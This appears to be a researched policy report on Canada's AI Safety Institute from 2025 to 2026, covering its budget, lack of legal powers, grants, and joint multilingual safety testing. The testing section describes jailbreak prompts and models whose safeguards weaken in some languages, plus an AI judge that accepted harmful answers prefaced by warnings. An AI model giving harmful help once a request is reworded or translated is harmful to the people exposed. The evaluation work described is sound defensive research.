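# The Canadian AI Safety Institute under AI Minister Evan Solomon, 2025–2026

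## The institute Solomon inherited and the policy he brought

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal office that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and funds outside research on them. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government launched it in November 2024 with $50 million (Canadian). In May 2025 Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, made the former broadcaster Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister, and within weeks Solomon announced that he would put adoption of the technology ahead of regulating it. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes around then. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI.

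CAISI kept its name, and in 2026 the government gave it a further $50 million. More surprisingly, it took on company reviews, which were not in its founding plan. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the institute began looking at the safety protocols of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, as CTV News reported in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

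### A research office without legal powers

That modest plan, set out in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), placed CAISI inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and research. A dedicated office there would oversee the research agenda and deal with foreign partners. Most of the research would happen elsewhere, in two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) would fund projects that scientists proposed. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency, would carry out projects that the government chose, for example on cybersecurity or jointly with other countries' safety institutes.

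The institute's budget was $50 million over five years, an average of $10 million a year, and more than half of the total went to CIFAR. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) put CIFAR's share at $27 million, which would leave about $23 million for the NRC's projects and the office in ISED. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that CIFAR's share also had to cover staff scientists at the three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and Vector in Toronto).

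Testing AI models was part of the mandate from the start, but a senior official told Hemmadi at the launch that Ottawa was still working out which risks to test for and whether to ask for models before their release. Companies were already submitting models voluntarily to the British and American institutes. The American institute had reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, although the British one had had trouble getting access to models. A month after the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, asked whether CAISI would concentrate on the gravest global risks, such as loss of control over advanced systems, and whether it would do any policy work at all.

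The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) had no apparent power to compel anyone. Neither the launch release nor the briefing that officials wrote for the responsible minister that month, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED)'s *Question Period Note* (2024), mentions a founding statute or any power to demand documents, block a release or fine a company. In July 2026 the institute's web page still described research, joint testing and guidance, and the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) listed it under "advisory bodies, offices or processes". That CAISI lacked such powers is inferred from the absence of any mention of them, but the inference is fairly safe. On 25 February 2026 Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, told senators that Canada did not yet have a general statute on AI, according to the Standing Senate Committee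 on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), so there was no AI law that could have given CAISI these powers.

### The law that lapsed

When the government launched CAISI, it presented the institute as part of a set of measures that included the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build generative AI. The Liberals had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required firms that develop or deploy "high-impact" AI systems to identify and reduce the risks.

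By November 2024 AIDA was stuck in committee. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued. This ended the session and killed all unfinished bills, including AIDA, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained in *An election is looming* (2025). Stevenson and da Mota's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* points out that the bill had spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing one enforceable rule.

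Few people had liked the bill. Businesses found it vague and feared it would hurt innovation, while digital rights groups wanted stronger enforcement. Attard-Frost (2025), a researcher on Canadian AI governance, listed the lack of an independent regulator and an exclusionary consultation among the objections. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, counted 216 businesses and industry groups in the government's meetings on the bill, compared with 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups.

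Under AIDA, CAISI's research could have helped a regulator decide what the developer of a high-impact system had to test, and how. Without AIDA, its findings could still inform the voluntary code, or regulators in fields such as health and finance, but no Canadian law obliged AI developers to act on them.

### A minister without a department of his own

Solomon had hosted political programmes on the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, and was running a media company in New York when Carney recruited him. He is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation but has no department of his own. Lunau (2026) explained in *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, published in the magazine *The Walrus*, that his ministry sits within ISED, which also supports the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, and whose mission is partly to help businesses grow. Solomon is also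 responsible for quantum technology and the federal economic development agency for southern Ontario. Lunau observed that links to business are "baked into his role".

The arrangement put CAISI and the new minister in the same department but gave him authority over only part of AI policy. Solomon is responsible for the law on how private companies handle personal data and for much of the funding for computing power. The justice minister is responsible for criminal law on deepfakes, the heritage minister for online harms, and the public safety minister for cybersecurity. The Treasury Board sets the rules for the government's own use of AI. Michael Geist (2025), a law professor, wrote that the office looked in some ways like "an impossible job dressed up in ambition".

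### Adoption first

Solomon gave his first speech as minister in Ottawa on 10 June 2025. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) reported him saying that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He did not want to saddle the "bucking bronco" of AI innovation, only to "make sure that the horse doesn't kick people in the face" by protecting data and privacy. He said the old bill was "not gone", but the government would have to re-examine it. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* listed his four priorities as scaling up the Canadian industry, driving adoption, winning public trust and securing sovereignty over the technology. He said designing a purely Canadian regulatory solution would be a "waste of time".

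Thirteen days later he was more definite, telling Hemmadi (2025), in *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*, that AIDA would not come back wholesale, though the government might revive parts of it. He also said "we can't have no regulation and have the Wild West". At an industry conference in Montréal in September he said that "adoption moves at the speed of trust", and he began describing good regulation as "light, tight, and right".

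Solomon appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee on 5 February 2026, after 11 invitations by the chair's count, and stayed for one of the two hours the committee had voted for. He never mentions AIDA in the transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026). He offered narrower measures instead. He would introduce a new privacy law, the justice minister's Bill C-16 would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, and the heritage minister was looking at the harms of social media. CAISI appeared under "protect", the third pillar of a national strategy then close to publication. After the minister left, Schaan told the MPs that the need for a general AI law was "an open debate" and that existing regulators had plenty of room to act. He cited the officials who assess medical devices that use AI, and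 privacy law that would let people learn which of their data an automated decision had used.

Solomon inherited the idea that safety is a means to trust, and trust a means to adoption. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who launched CAISI, said in 2024 that users needed to feel AI was safe, because trust would encourage adoption and adoption would raise productivity. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, also expected the institute's research to lay a foundation for business use, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*.

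The emphasis did change. Officials write short notes to prepare ministers for questions in Parliament, and two of them on CAISI are public. The suggested answer for Champagne in November 2024 began with the need to ensure the safety of the most powerful systems. The one for Solomon, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), began with AI's "promise" and added that its power "can surface questions about risk and safety". The background pages of both notes listed bioweapons among the dangers, and both notes described the same two research streams and the same $50 million.

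### The argument over light regulation

Solomon's case for AI adoption rests largely on productivity. In June 2025 he said that big companies were using AI but small and medium-sized ones were not, and that wide adoption could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to 8%. The federal budget that autumn cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 1.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade.

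Evidence from firms was much weaker. The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, found no link between AI adoption and short-term productivity gains at Canadian companies, but its data came from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. A KPMG survey from November 2025 is harder to dismiss. In it, 93% of 753 executives said their organisations used AI in some way, but only 2% of business leaders reported a return on their investment in generative AI. Ajay Agrawal, an economist who advised Solomon on the strategy, told Lunau that no national productivity statistics showed an effect yet. He thought one might still come, as it did with computers. Solomon said the transformation was in "phase one".

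That may prove right, but it is an argument for promoting AI and does not show that regulation was the obstacle. Canadian firms were slow to adopt AI while Canada had no AI law. At most, the prospect of AIDA could have made them hesitate.

Solomon and his critics both appeal to public trust, and they start from the same polls. In the 2024 Edelman Trust Barometer, 31% of Canadians said they trusted AI, 19 points below the global average. A federal study cited by Toronto Life found that half the population sees AI as a threat to humanity. Solomon sees this distrust as a barrier to adoption that privacy law, action on deepfakes and safety research can lower. His critics also cite a 2025 Leger survey in which 85% of Canadians wanted the government to regulate AI for safe and ethical use.

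Ron Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats. In September 2025 he argued that AI had made disinformation and cybercrime cheap, and that the minister's job was to reduce such risks. His op-ed, summarised in Citizen Lab's *Canada’s New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025), called for more regulation, and he later specified mandatory transparency and independent audits for AI companies. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think twice* objected to the urgency itself and called for stronger governance and more say for workers and the public.

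Solomon replied that laws were coming. Osman (2026) reported in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit* that the government had tabled four bills on digital safety by mid-June 2026, though many of their measures would not be enforced for years. A gap remains, because a privacy law applies to a company that misuses personal data but does not obviously apply to one whose model helps a stranger write malware. Such dangers are a large part of what CAISI studies.

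Pressure from Washington was the other main reason for caution. The Trump administration had warned against "excessive regulation" of AI and threatened to retaliate against governments that put new requirements on American technology firms. Canada had already faced American pushback over its digital services tax and its Online News Act. Schaan told the senators in February 2026 that Canada, the European Union, Australia and the United States had been on nearly the same path until the American government changed course, and that Canada was now in the middle. On 1 June 2026, a witness warned the House industry committee that if Canadian rules were too prescriptive, talent and capital would leave and AI would be no safer.

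Stevenson and da Mota, by contrast, wrote that the major economies Canada trades with had moved decisively to regulate, which makes Canada look late rather than prudent. They also doubted that AIDA had been the right approach, and saw a better role for Canada in coordinating other countries' rules. Solomon edged in that direction after saying in June 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to accept limits on AI. In September 2026 he said he had talked with his international counterparts about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

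At the ethics committee, Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault asked what Solomon would do about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, given the warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Canadian pioneers of the field. Solomon answered that experts disagreed, citing Rich Sutton of the Alberta institute, and that the government's job was "not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers". Thériault replied that the experts agreed there was a danger and disagreed only about how much time was left.

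He then asked whether Canada should back a pause in development and work with other countries to prevent a race. "We have invested $50 million in the AI safety institute," Solomon replied, adding that Bengio was working with it. The Trudeau government had committed that money for research in its 2024 budget. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told MPs in a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca that the institute was a step in the right direction. But he said its budget was very small and it had no mandate to monitor autonomous AI agents.

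## Money, mandate and name: from the 2025 task force to Budget 2026

Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, the government held a public consultation and issued two budgets, a spring fiscal update and a national AI strategy. Each was a chance to change CAISI's funding or mandate, but only the strategy, released in June 2026, clearly did so. It gave the institute $50 million and more specific tasks, but no schedule for the spending.

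### Thirty days of consultation

In autumn 2025 Solomon set up an AI Strategy Task Force of 28 experts and gave the public 30 days to submit their views. One of the themes was safety and public trust. His officials had given him a talking point on it that September, in ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025): "Ensuring safety is critical to building public trust in AI systems."

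More than 11,000 responses came in, and a summary followed on 2 February 2026. Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026) highlighted mainly economic messages from it. Respondents wanted a domestic market for Canadian AI, better access to capital and government contracts, and perhaps a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Research Money follows research and innovation funding, so its selection probably leans towards business. Solomon later wrote that he had also heard from Indigenous leaders, labour and environmental groups, and people concerned about AI safety and children's welfare, but he did not say what any of them wanted for CAISI.

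Critics such as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives thought the consultation was rushed. Thirty days is a short time to answer questions ranging from data centres to children's safety, and a tight deadline favours organisations with staff who write submissions professionally. Many people responded anyway, but the number of responses doesn't show how fairly the government weighed them.

### A budget and an update that left the institute alone

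Carney's first budget, in November 2025, put most of its AI money into computing power. It committed nearly $926 million over five years to large-scale public AI infrastructure under Canadian control. But $800 million of that came from the Trudeau government's compute strategy, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI and Buy Canadian strategies likely to launch in 2026*. Only about $126 million, or 14%, was new. The Dais also found that almost 90% of all the direct AI funding in the budget was not new.

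The compute money was not for CAISI, and the budget seems to have left the institute's funding unchanged. Three months later, Solomon was still telling MPs that the government had invested $50 million in the institute, the Trudeau government's original figure.

CAISI's parent department, ISED, had to find savings. *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2026-27 Departmental Plan* lists planned cuts of $723.8 million in 2026–27, rising to $936.5 million two years later. The first year's cut is more than 14 times CAISI's original five-year budget. The department began with industrial programmes, including parts of the Global Innovation Clusters and the Net Zero Accelerator. It is unclear whether any of the cuts affected CAISI.

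*Federal budget 2025*, an article in *The Conversation*, argued that the government was playing down regulation and guardrails by aiming the funding chiefly at adoption and overlooking the risks of relying too heavily on AI. This describes the spending fairly, although safety researchers also need computing power. The Dais worried about savings at Statistics Canada, which had dropped surveys tracking AI use after earlier cuts. Further cuts could leave the government with less data on AI adoption, which was central to its policy.

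Global News (2026) reported that the Spring Economic Update of 28 April 2026 outlined six "pillars" of the coming AI strategy but proposed no funding for them. The update's centrepiece was a sovereign wealth fund of the kind some respondents had suggested. BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* reported an initial federal contribution of $25 billion to the fund, which is meant for many kinds of Canadian projects and companies.

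### What AI for All promised

The strategy, AI for All, appeared on 4 June 2026. *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) called it delayed. Its text, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), starts from the fact that only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government wants 60% to use it by 2034. The strategy identifies low literacy and low trust as the main obstacles, and cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. It adds a target to the argument Champagne made when he launched CAISI.

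CAISI is in a list of six actions under the strategy's first pillar, on protecting Canadians and democracy. The government promises $50 million "to expand the capabilities" of the institute so it can track emerging AI risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) repeated the promise of transparent evaluations when he announced the strategy.

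CAISI was already responsible for research and testing, as The Logic reported when the institute launched. Tracking emerging risks is closer to a new task because it requires permanent monitoring of the technology, which grants for separate projects do not provide.

The word "transparent" may matter more. Outsiders can check what a company says about its own model if CAISI publishes its evaluations, but not if the results go only to the company and the government. The government did not define the word, or specify which models CAISI would evaluate, whether it would see them before release, or what would happen if a company refused to take part.

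The other five actions in the list show how much safety work the government planned outside the institute, or at least without naming it:

- a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme, to help people identify trustworthy products
- renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's work on AI
- measures such as watermarks, so that people can recognise AI-generated content
- work with frontier AI companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats
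- research with police and intelligence agencies on fraud, extortion and cyber defence

CAISI would be an obvious adviser on several of these. Certification in particular requires someone to decide which tests a product must pass, and the strategy leaves open who that will be.

CFJC Today, a news site in British Columbia, described the strategy as "light on timelines and details". The law firm Blakes could not tell from it whether the government had legislation ready to support one of its policy goals. The government had tabled four digital safety bills by mid-June, which partly resolved the uncertainty about legislation.

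The complaint about timelines is more justified for CAISI than for the strategy as a whole. The government set dates for its economic aims, including up to 250,000 new jobs and a world-leading supercomputer by 2031, but none for the institute's first evaluation or first report on emerging risks. The government says in the strategy's conclusion that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate, so it will keep reviewing and updating the plan. That is a decent reason not to fix the details of tests years ahead, but it does not explain why the money has no schedule.

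### Fifty million dollars over how many years?

The $50 million promised to CAISI has no start date, end date or annual amount. In the same document, the government did specify a period for another $50 million, to be provided "over five years" to modernise the federal Job Bank.

The passage on CAISI also does not mention the original $50 million. The new sum is probably in addition to it, because the government wrote that it "will invest" the money to "expand" an institute that already had a five-year budget. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) also lists CAISI and the three national AI institutes as receiving more than $200 million between them. If the new sum is additional, the two commitments to CAISI total $100 million.

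The institute's yearly budget depends on the missing dates. The original plan averages $10 million a year and should last until about 2029. If the government spreads the new money evenly over five years from 2026, CAISI will have about $20 million a year while the two commitments overlap. If the new money starts only when the old runs out, the institute will stay at about $10 million a year for a decade, and inflation will reduce its value. The word "expand" fits the first schedule much better, but the government has not committed to that schedule.

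### Budget 2026

A budget is the natural place to publish such a schedule. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), subtitled *Masters of our destiny*, came out on 5 November. It is unclear whether it contains money for CAISI or for another body doing the same work.

The few signs are mostly negative. The Government of Canada opens its chapter on security, *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), by saying that it is "advancing the safe and responsible use" of AI, but it does not name the institute there. The new measures it highlights concern defence, online safety and disaster preparedness in First Nations communities. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) mentions funding for "digital regulation and AI governance", which could include CAISI or cover only the new regulator described below.

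Osborne (2026) reviewed the budget's digital measures in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* for the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank. She listed $1 billion for government IT projects and a plan to help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, but not CAISI. Her subject was digital sovereignty, though, so she could easily have passed over a small line for a research office. Even if the budget did omit CAISI, that would not cancel the June promise, since the government can pay for it through the department's ordinary spending.

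The regulator is a separate body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and the government gave it $176.3 million over five years. That averages about $35 million a year, three and a half times CAISI's original budget. Solomon called it "a regulator with teeth". *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (Cole, 2026) describes its planned powers. The commission could impose rules on companies that run social media or AI chatbots, issue binding orders and compel audits. It could also fine a company up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is higher.

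Solomon had warned against too much regulation, but he was now funding a regulator with power over some AI companies. That regulator, the commission, covers privacy and online harms. Dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons therefore stay with CAISI, which can study them but apparently cannot order companies to address them.

The commission is also unlikely to open soon. Cole noted that the privacy bill behind it had not passed, and that the government had earlier said setting up the commission could take 18 months. Critics have attacked its broad mandate and warned that age checks could lead to more surveillance. If it opens, it will need people who can test chatbots, and CAISI could supply some of that expertise.

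### CAISI's share

The $50 million in AI for All is about 2% of the strategy's $2.3 billion. The table lists it with other federal commitments. The commitments cover different periods, so only the totals are comparable.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, original plan | $50 million | 2024 |
| CAISI, AI for All | $50 million | June 2026 |
| Creative Technology Program, for creators who use AI | $50 million | June 2026 |
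| Commercialisation at the national AI institutes | $130 million | June 2026 |
| LawZero, Canada's share | $150 million | September 2026 |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | $176.3 million | November 2026 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, for scaling up AI companies | $500 million | June 2026 |
| Computing power for smaller businesses | $700 million | June 2026 |

The government promised 14 times as much for small firms' computing as for the institute that is supposed to find out whether AI models are dangerous. The institute's small share does not necessarily mean it is a low priority, because computing power is expensive, and an office that funds research and tests models can do a lot with far less than a data centre costs.

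The government's support for LawZero makes it harder to argue that Ottawa neglected safety. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit in Montréal in 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to have no memory or goals of its own and to act as a check on other models. LawZero started with a reported US$30 million from donors. In February 2026, Solomon said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", The Logic reported. Canada's $150 million followed in September, one and a half times what the government has promised CAISI in both rounds together.

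In the strategy, the government placed LawZero under the fifth pillar, "scaling Canadian champions", alongside Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. It wrote that safe-by-design research could produce world-leading solutions if developers scaled it commercially. LawZero therefore fits the adoption-first policy, as a safety project that might also become an export.

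The case for spending the money this way is that Scientist AI, if it works, could restrain dangerous systems directly, while an evaluation can only warn about them. But it is a large bet on one technical approach, and LawZero cannot replace a public testing body because it will be developing its own system, which somebody independent will also have to check.

### A name that stayed

Canada kept "safety" in its institute's name after Britain and the United States dropped it from theirs. Official statements still used "Canadian AI Safety Institute" in October 2026, and no later change is known. The name also appears in AI for All and in the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, a parliamentary briefing note that officials updated after the strategy came out. The September 2025 note for Solomon mistakenly calls it the "Canadian Artificial Safety Institute" in a question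 about why the government created it.

The government has not explained why it kept the institute's name, but the likely reason is that changing it would have weakened the case for adopting AI and gained little. The government tells Canadians that they can trust AI because somebody is looking after safety, and the first pillar of its strategy opens with the claim that Canada's ability to harness AI "begins with safety". Australia also uses the name, and the strategy mentions work with its AI Safety Institute.

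The institute's name is weak evidence of what it does. Britain's institute still tests advanced models under its new name, and keeping the old name does not make CAISI better equipped to test them. A change of name in Canada might have meant more if the government had also moved CAISI towards national security. AI for All instead put cyber and national security threats in a separate action and gave CAISI the broader job of tracking emerging risks, which is still usually called "safety" work.

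## What the institute did: research, testing and foreign partnerships

Between Solomon's appointment and early December 2026, CAISI mostly paid for research and worked with similar institutes abroad. It funded 24 projects through CIFAR, started 13 with the NRC and took part in model tests that other institutes led. It also published advice on how to report such tests. But it is not known to have published its own evaluation of any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

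### Grants through CIFAR

CIFAR announced the first ten projects on 4 June 2025. Each received a one-year "Catalyst" grant of $100,000, which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks's *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025). Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing safeguards for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a black box like an aircraft's. In Montréal, Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for weaknesses in language models. Yoshua Bengio received a grant for work towards a guardrail that monitors AI agents. LawZero is trying to build something similar with far more money.

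In November 2025 CIFAR added two larger, longer-running "Solution Networks". Each received $700,000, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Ebrahim Bagheri and Maura Grossman lead one on protecting courts from evidence faked with AI. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri lead the other, on AI models' bias against speakers of particular dialects. The two networks and the ten Catalyst grants account for all of the $2.4 million that Davidson (2026) gives for 2025 in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*.

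| Awards | Announced | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, first round | June 2025 | 10 | $1 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $1.4 million |
| Alignment Project grants | February 2026 | 4 | $660,000 for the first year |
| Catalyst grants, second round | March 2026 | 8 | over $1 million |

By March 2026, 16 months into a five-year programme, these awards came to a little over $4 million, about 15% of CIFAR's $27 million. That is a slow start, though that money also has to pay for staff scientists at the three national institutes.

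The eight projects of March 2026 draw on the social sciences and humanities. Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026) describes a survey experiment by Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, who will test whether repeated conversations with a chatbot shift voters' attitudes more than a single conversation. Michael Inzlicht is studying whether a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust bad medical advice. A team at the University of British Columbia is working out how to certify AI for particular professional roles, which the government could use in its planned certification programme.

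When CAISI launched, da Mota and Cass-Beggs asked whether it would concentrate on the most serious global risks. The CIFAR grants suggest that it has not. Several projects deal with the control of AI agents, but the two largest awards, about a third of the money, went to research on court evidence and dialect bias. Both problems already affect people, and a broad programme probably suits a country with many AI researchers and no frontier laboratory on the scale of OpenAI. But it leaves less money for the dangers that officials stress when they explain why the institute exists.

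In CIPHER, one of the first Catalyst projects, Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building an AI system to help people detect foreign interference in domestic politics. The system analyses more than one kind of media, and human experts contribute their own judgement because similar posts may come from a foreign campaign or from citizens who agree with each other. Once the system is trained, the researchers plan to distribute it through a worldwide network of civil society organisations. In January 2026 Davidson presented CIPHER as a highlight of the programme but described it as still in development, and gave no figures for how many campaigns it had found or how often it was wrong.

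### Thirteen projects at the NRC

Much less is public about the government-directed stream. In a briefing note for Solomon, ISED counted 13 projects with the NRC and named some of their subjects: deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. It did not list the researchers, budgets or results, and no known findings are labelled as coming from any of the 13 projects.

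Some of this work may be too sensitive or too new to publish, but even a list of titles and costs would help. CIFAR, by comparison, describes each of its grants in a paragraph.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says the stream also includes joint testing with foreign institutes. Detailed results are available for this testing. The best documented Canadian contribution is a test of AI models in Cantonese, part of a larger exercise by the International Network of government AI safety bodies.

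### Testing models in ten languages

Singapore's institute led the exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The testers wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, and whether another AI model could mark the answers reliably.

They started with 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The national teams translated these, in some cases only partly, into nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators also checked the answers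 and overruled the AI judge where they disagreed.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in most languages were slightly weaker than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

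The AI judge was useful as a first check but could not replace human reviewers. Its ratings differed from theirs on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the AI judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

These figures are rough because they come from one run per language, two models and a few annotators. The testers treated the method as more important than the scores.

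### What Canada contributed

Canada supplied work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to ISED. For Cantonese, the Canadian team used 48 prompts about private or sensitive information and 100 about intellectual property. They ran the prompts through Microsoft's Bing Translator, and a native speaker corrected the results, which needed a lot of editing because the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

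The team wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the legal and cultural context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless, such as one about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The team strongly advised the other institutes to consider regional context when they next build such a test.

Both models did reasonably well in Cantonese. They were about as likely to fail in English and succeed in Cantonese as the other way round. The AI judge was a bigger problem. For example, it accepted answers that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps. The Cantonese prompts also included no jailbreaks, the category in which the models did worst elsewhere, so the good result is less reassuring than it looks.

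The models produced false or meaningless text more often in Farsi and Telugu. When asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model switched to English and gave a short biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% of the Telugu answers and 8.9% of the Farsi ones. An English-speaking testing team that relied on an AI judge would therefore miss many failures in these languages, so Canada can usefully offer people who read Farsi and Telugu.

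But Canada's part does not show that CAISI can evaluate a model alone. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Australia and Japan independently repeated some of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, classifies Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya annotated answers without choosing the models or defining the measures. Canada did similar work, but the label would be harsh for a country with enough AI expertise to run such a test if it chose to pay for one.

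A later joint test covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The testers looked for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The Network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). CAISI hosted the meeting. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists Canada as a participant and again includes sections on Farsi and Telugu.

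The Network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

### Cohere and the advice to evaluators

In 2025 the federal government signed a memorandum of understanding with the Toronto company Cohere. It mostly concerned the use of AI in government but also provided for research with CAISI, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. ISED presented it as the start of partnerships with industry on safety research and testing. No results are known, and it is unclear whether CAISI can examine Cohere's models before their release.

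The agreement also puts CAISI in an awkward position, because its department promotes Cohere as a Canadian champion. People would have reason to ask how independent a favourable test result was.

CAISI offered a sensible answer to that problem in its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July 2026 as part of a series by members of the Network. The post recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the company whose model they test. It also recommends that they explain the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, and the uncertainty in the results.

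Its example of uncertainty is a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. If the evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better.

CAISI makes openness the default but would hold back some details. Evaluators should not publish instructions for a successful jailbreak, or data that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They should also keep many of their test questions private, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and developers might need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

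This is the closest CAISI has come to defining the "transparent evaluations" that the government promised a month earlier in AI for All. It would be a demanding standard, and the earlier multilingual exercise would not have fully met it, because the testers named the two models but concealed which one got which score.

The institute has not yet published a test of its own that uses the standard. In July 2026 its website had the blog post and a research agenda but no model evaluations, and none is known to have been published since. The Vector Institute, rather than CAISI, assessed 11 leading models in a study that Davidson counts among the CIFAR programme's highlights. In 2026 CAISI reviewed OpenAI's safety protocols, which is different from testing a model.

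A small institute can reasonably decide not to repeat what Britain already does well, but it then depends on foreign partners for access and expertise, and to choose what to test.

### One million dollars, announced twice

The first partnership under Solomon was with Britain. On 30 July 2025 he announced that CAISI would contribute $1 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced AI behave as people intend. Canada's share was about 3% of the fund, which the Government of Canada (2025) valued at $29 million. Other backers included Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million of new money from OpenAI, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

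Canada's contribution to the scheme was "up to $1 million" from CAISI, given through CIFAR specifically for research in Canada (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). In February 2026, CIFAR announced that it was committing $1 million to four Canadian projects under the same scheme. This is almost certainly the same money, because the amount, the fund and the route through CIFAR all match, and CIFAR did not describe it as additional.

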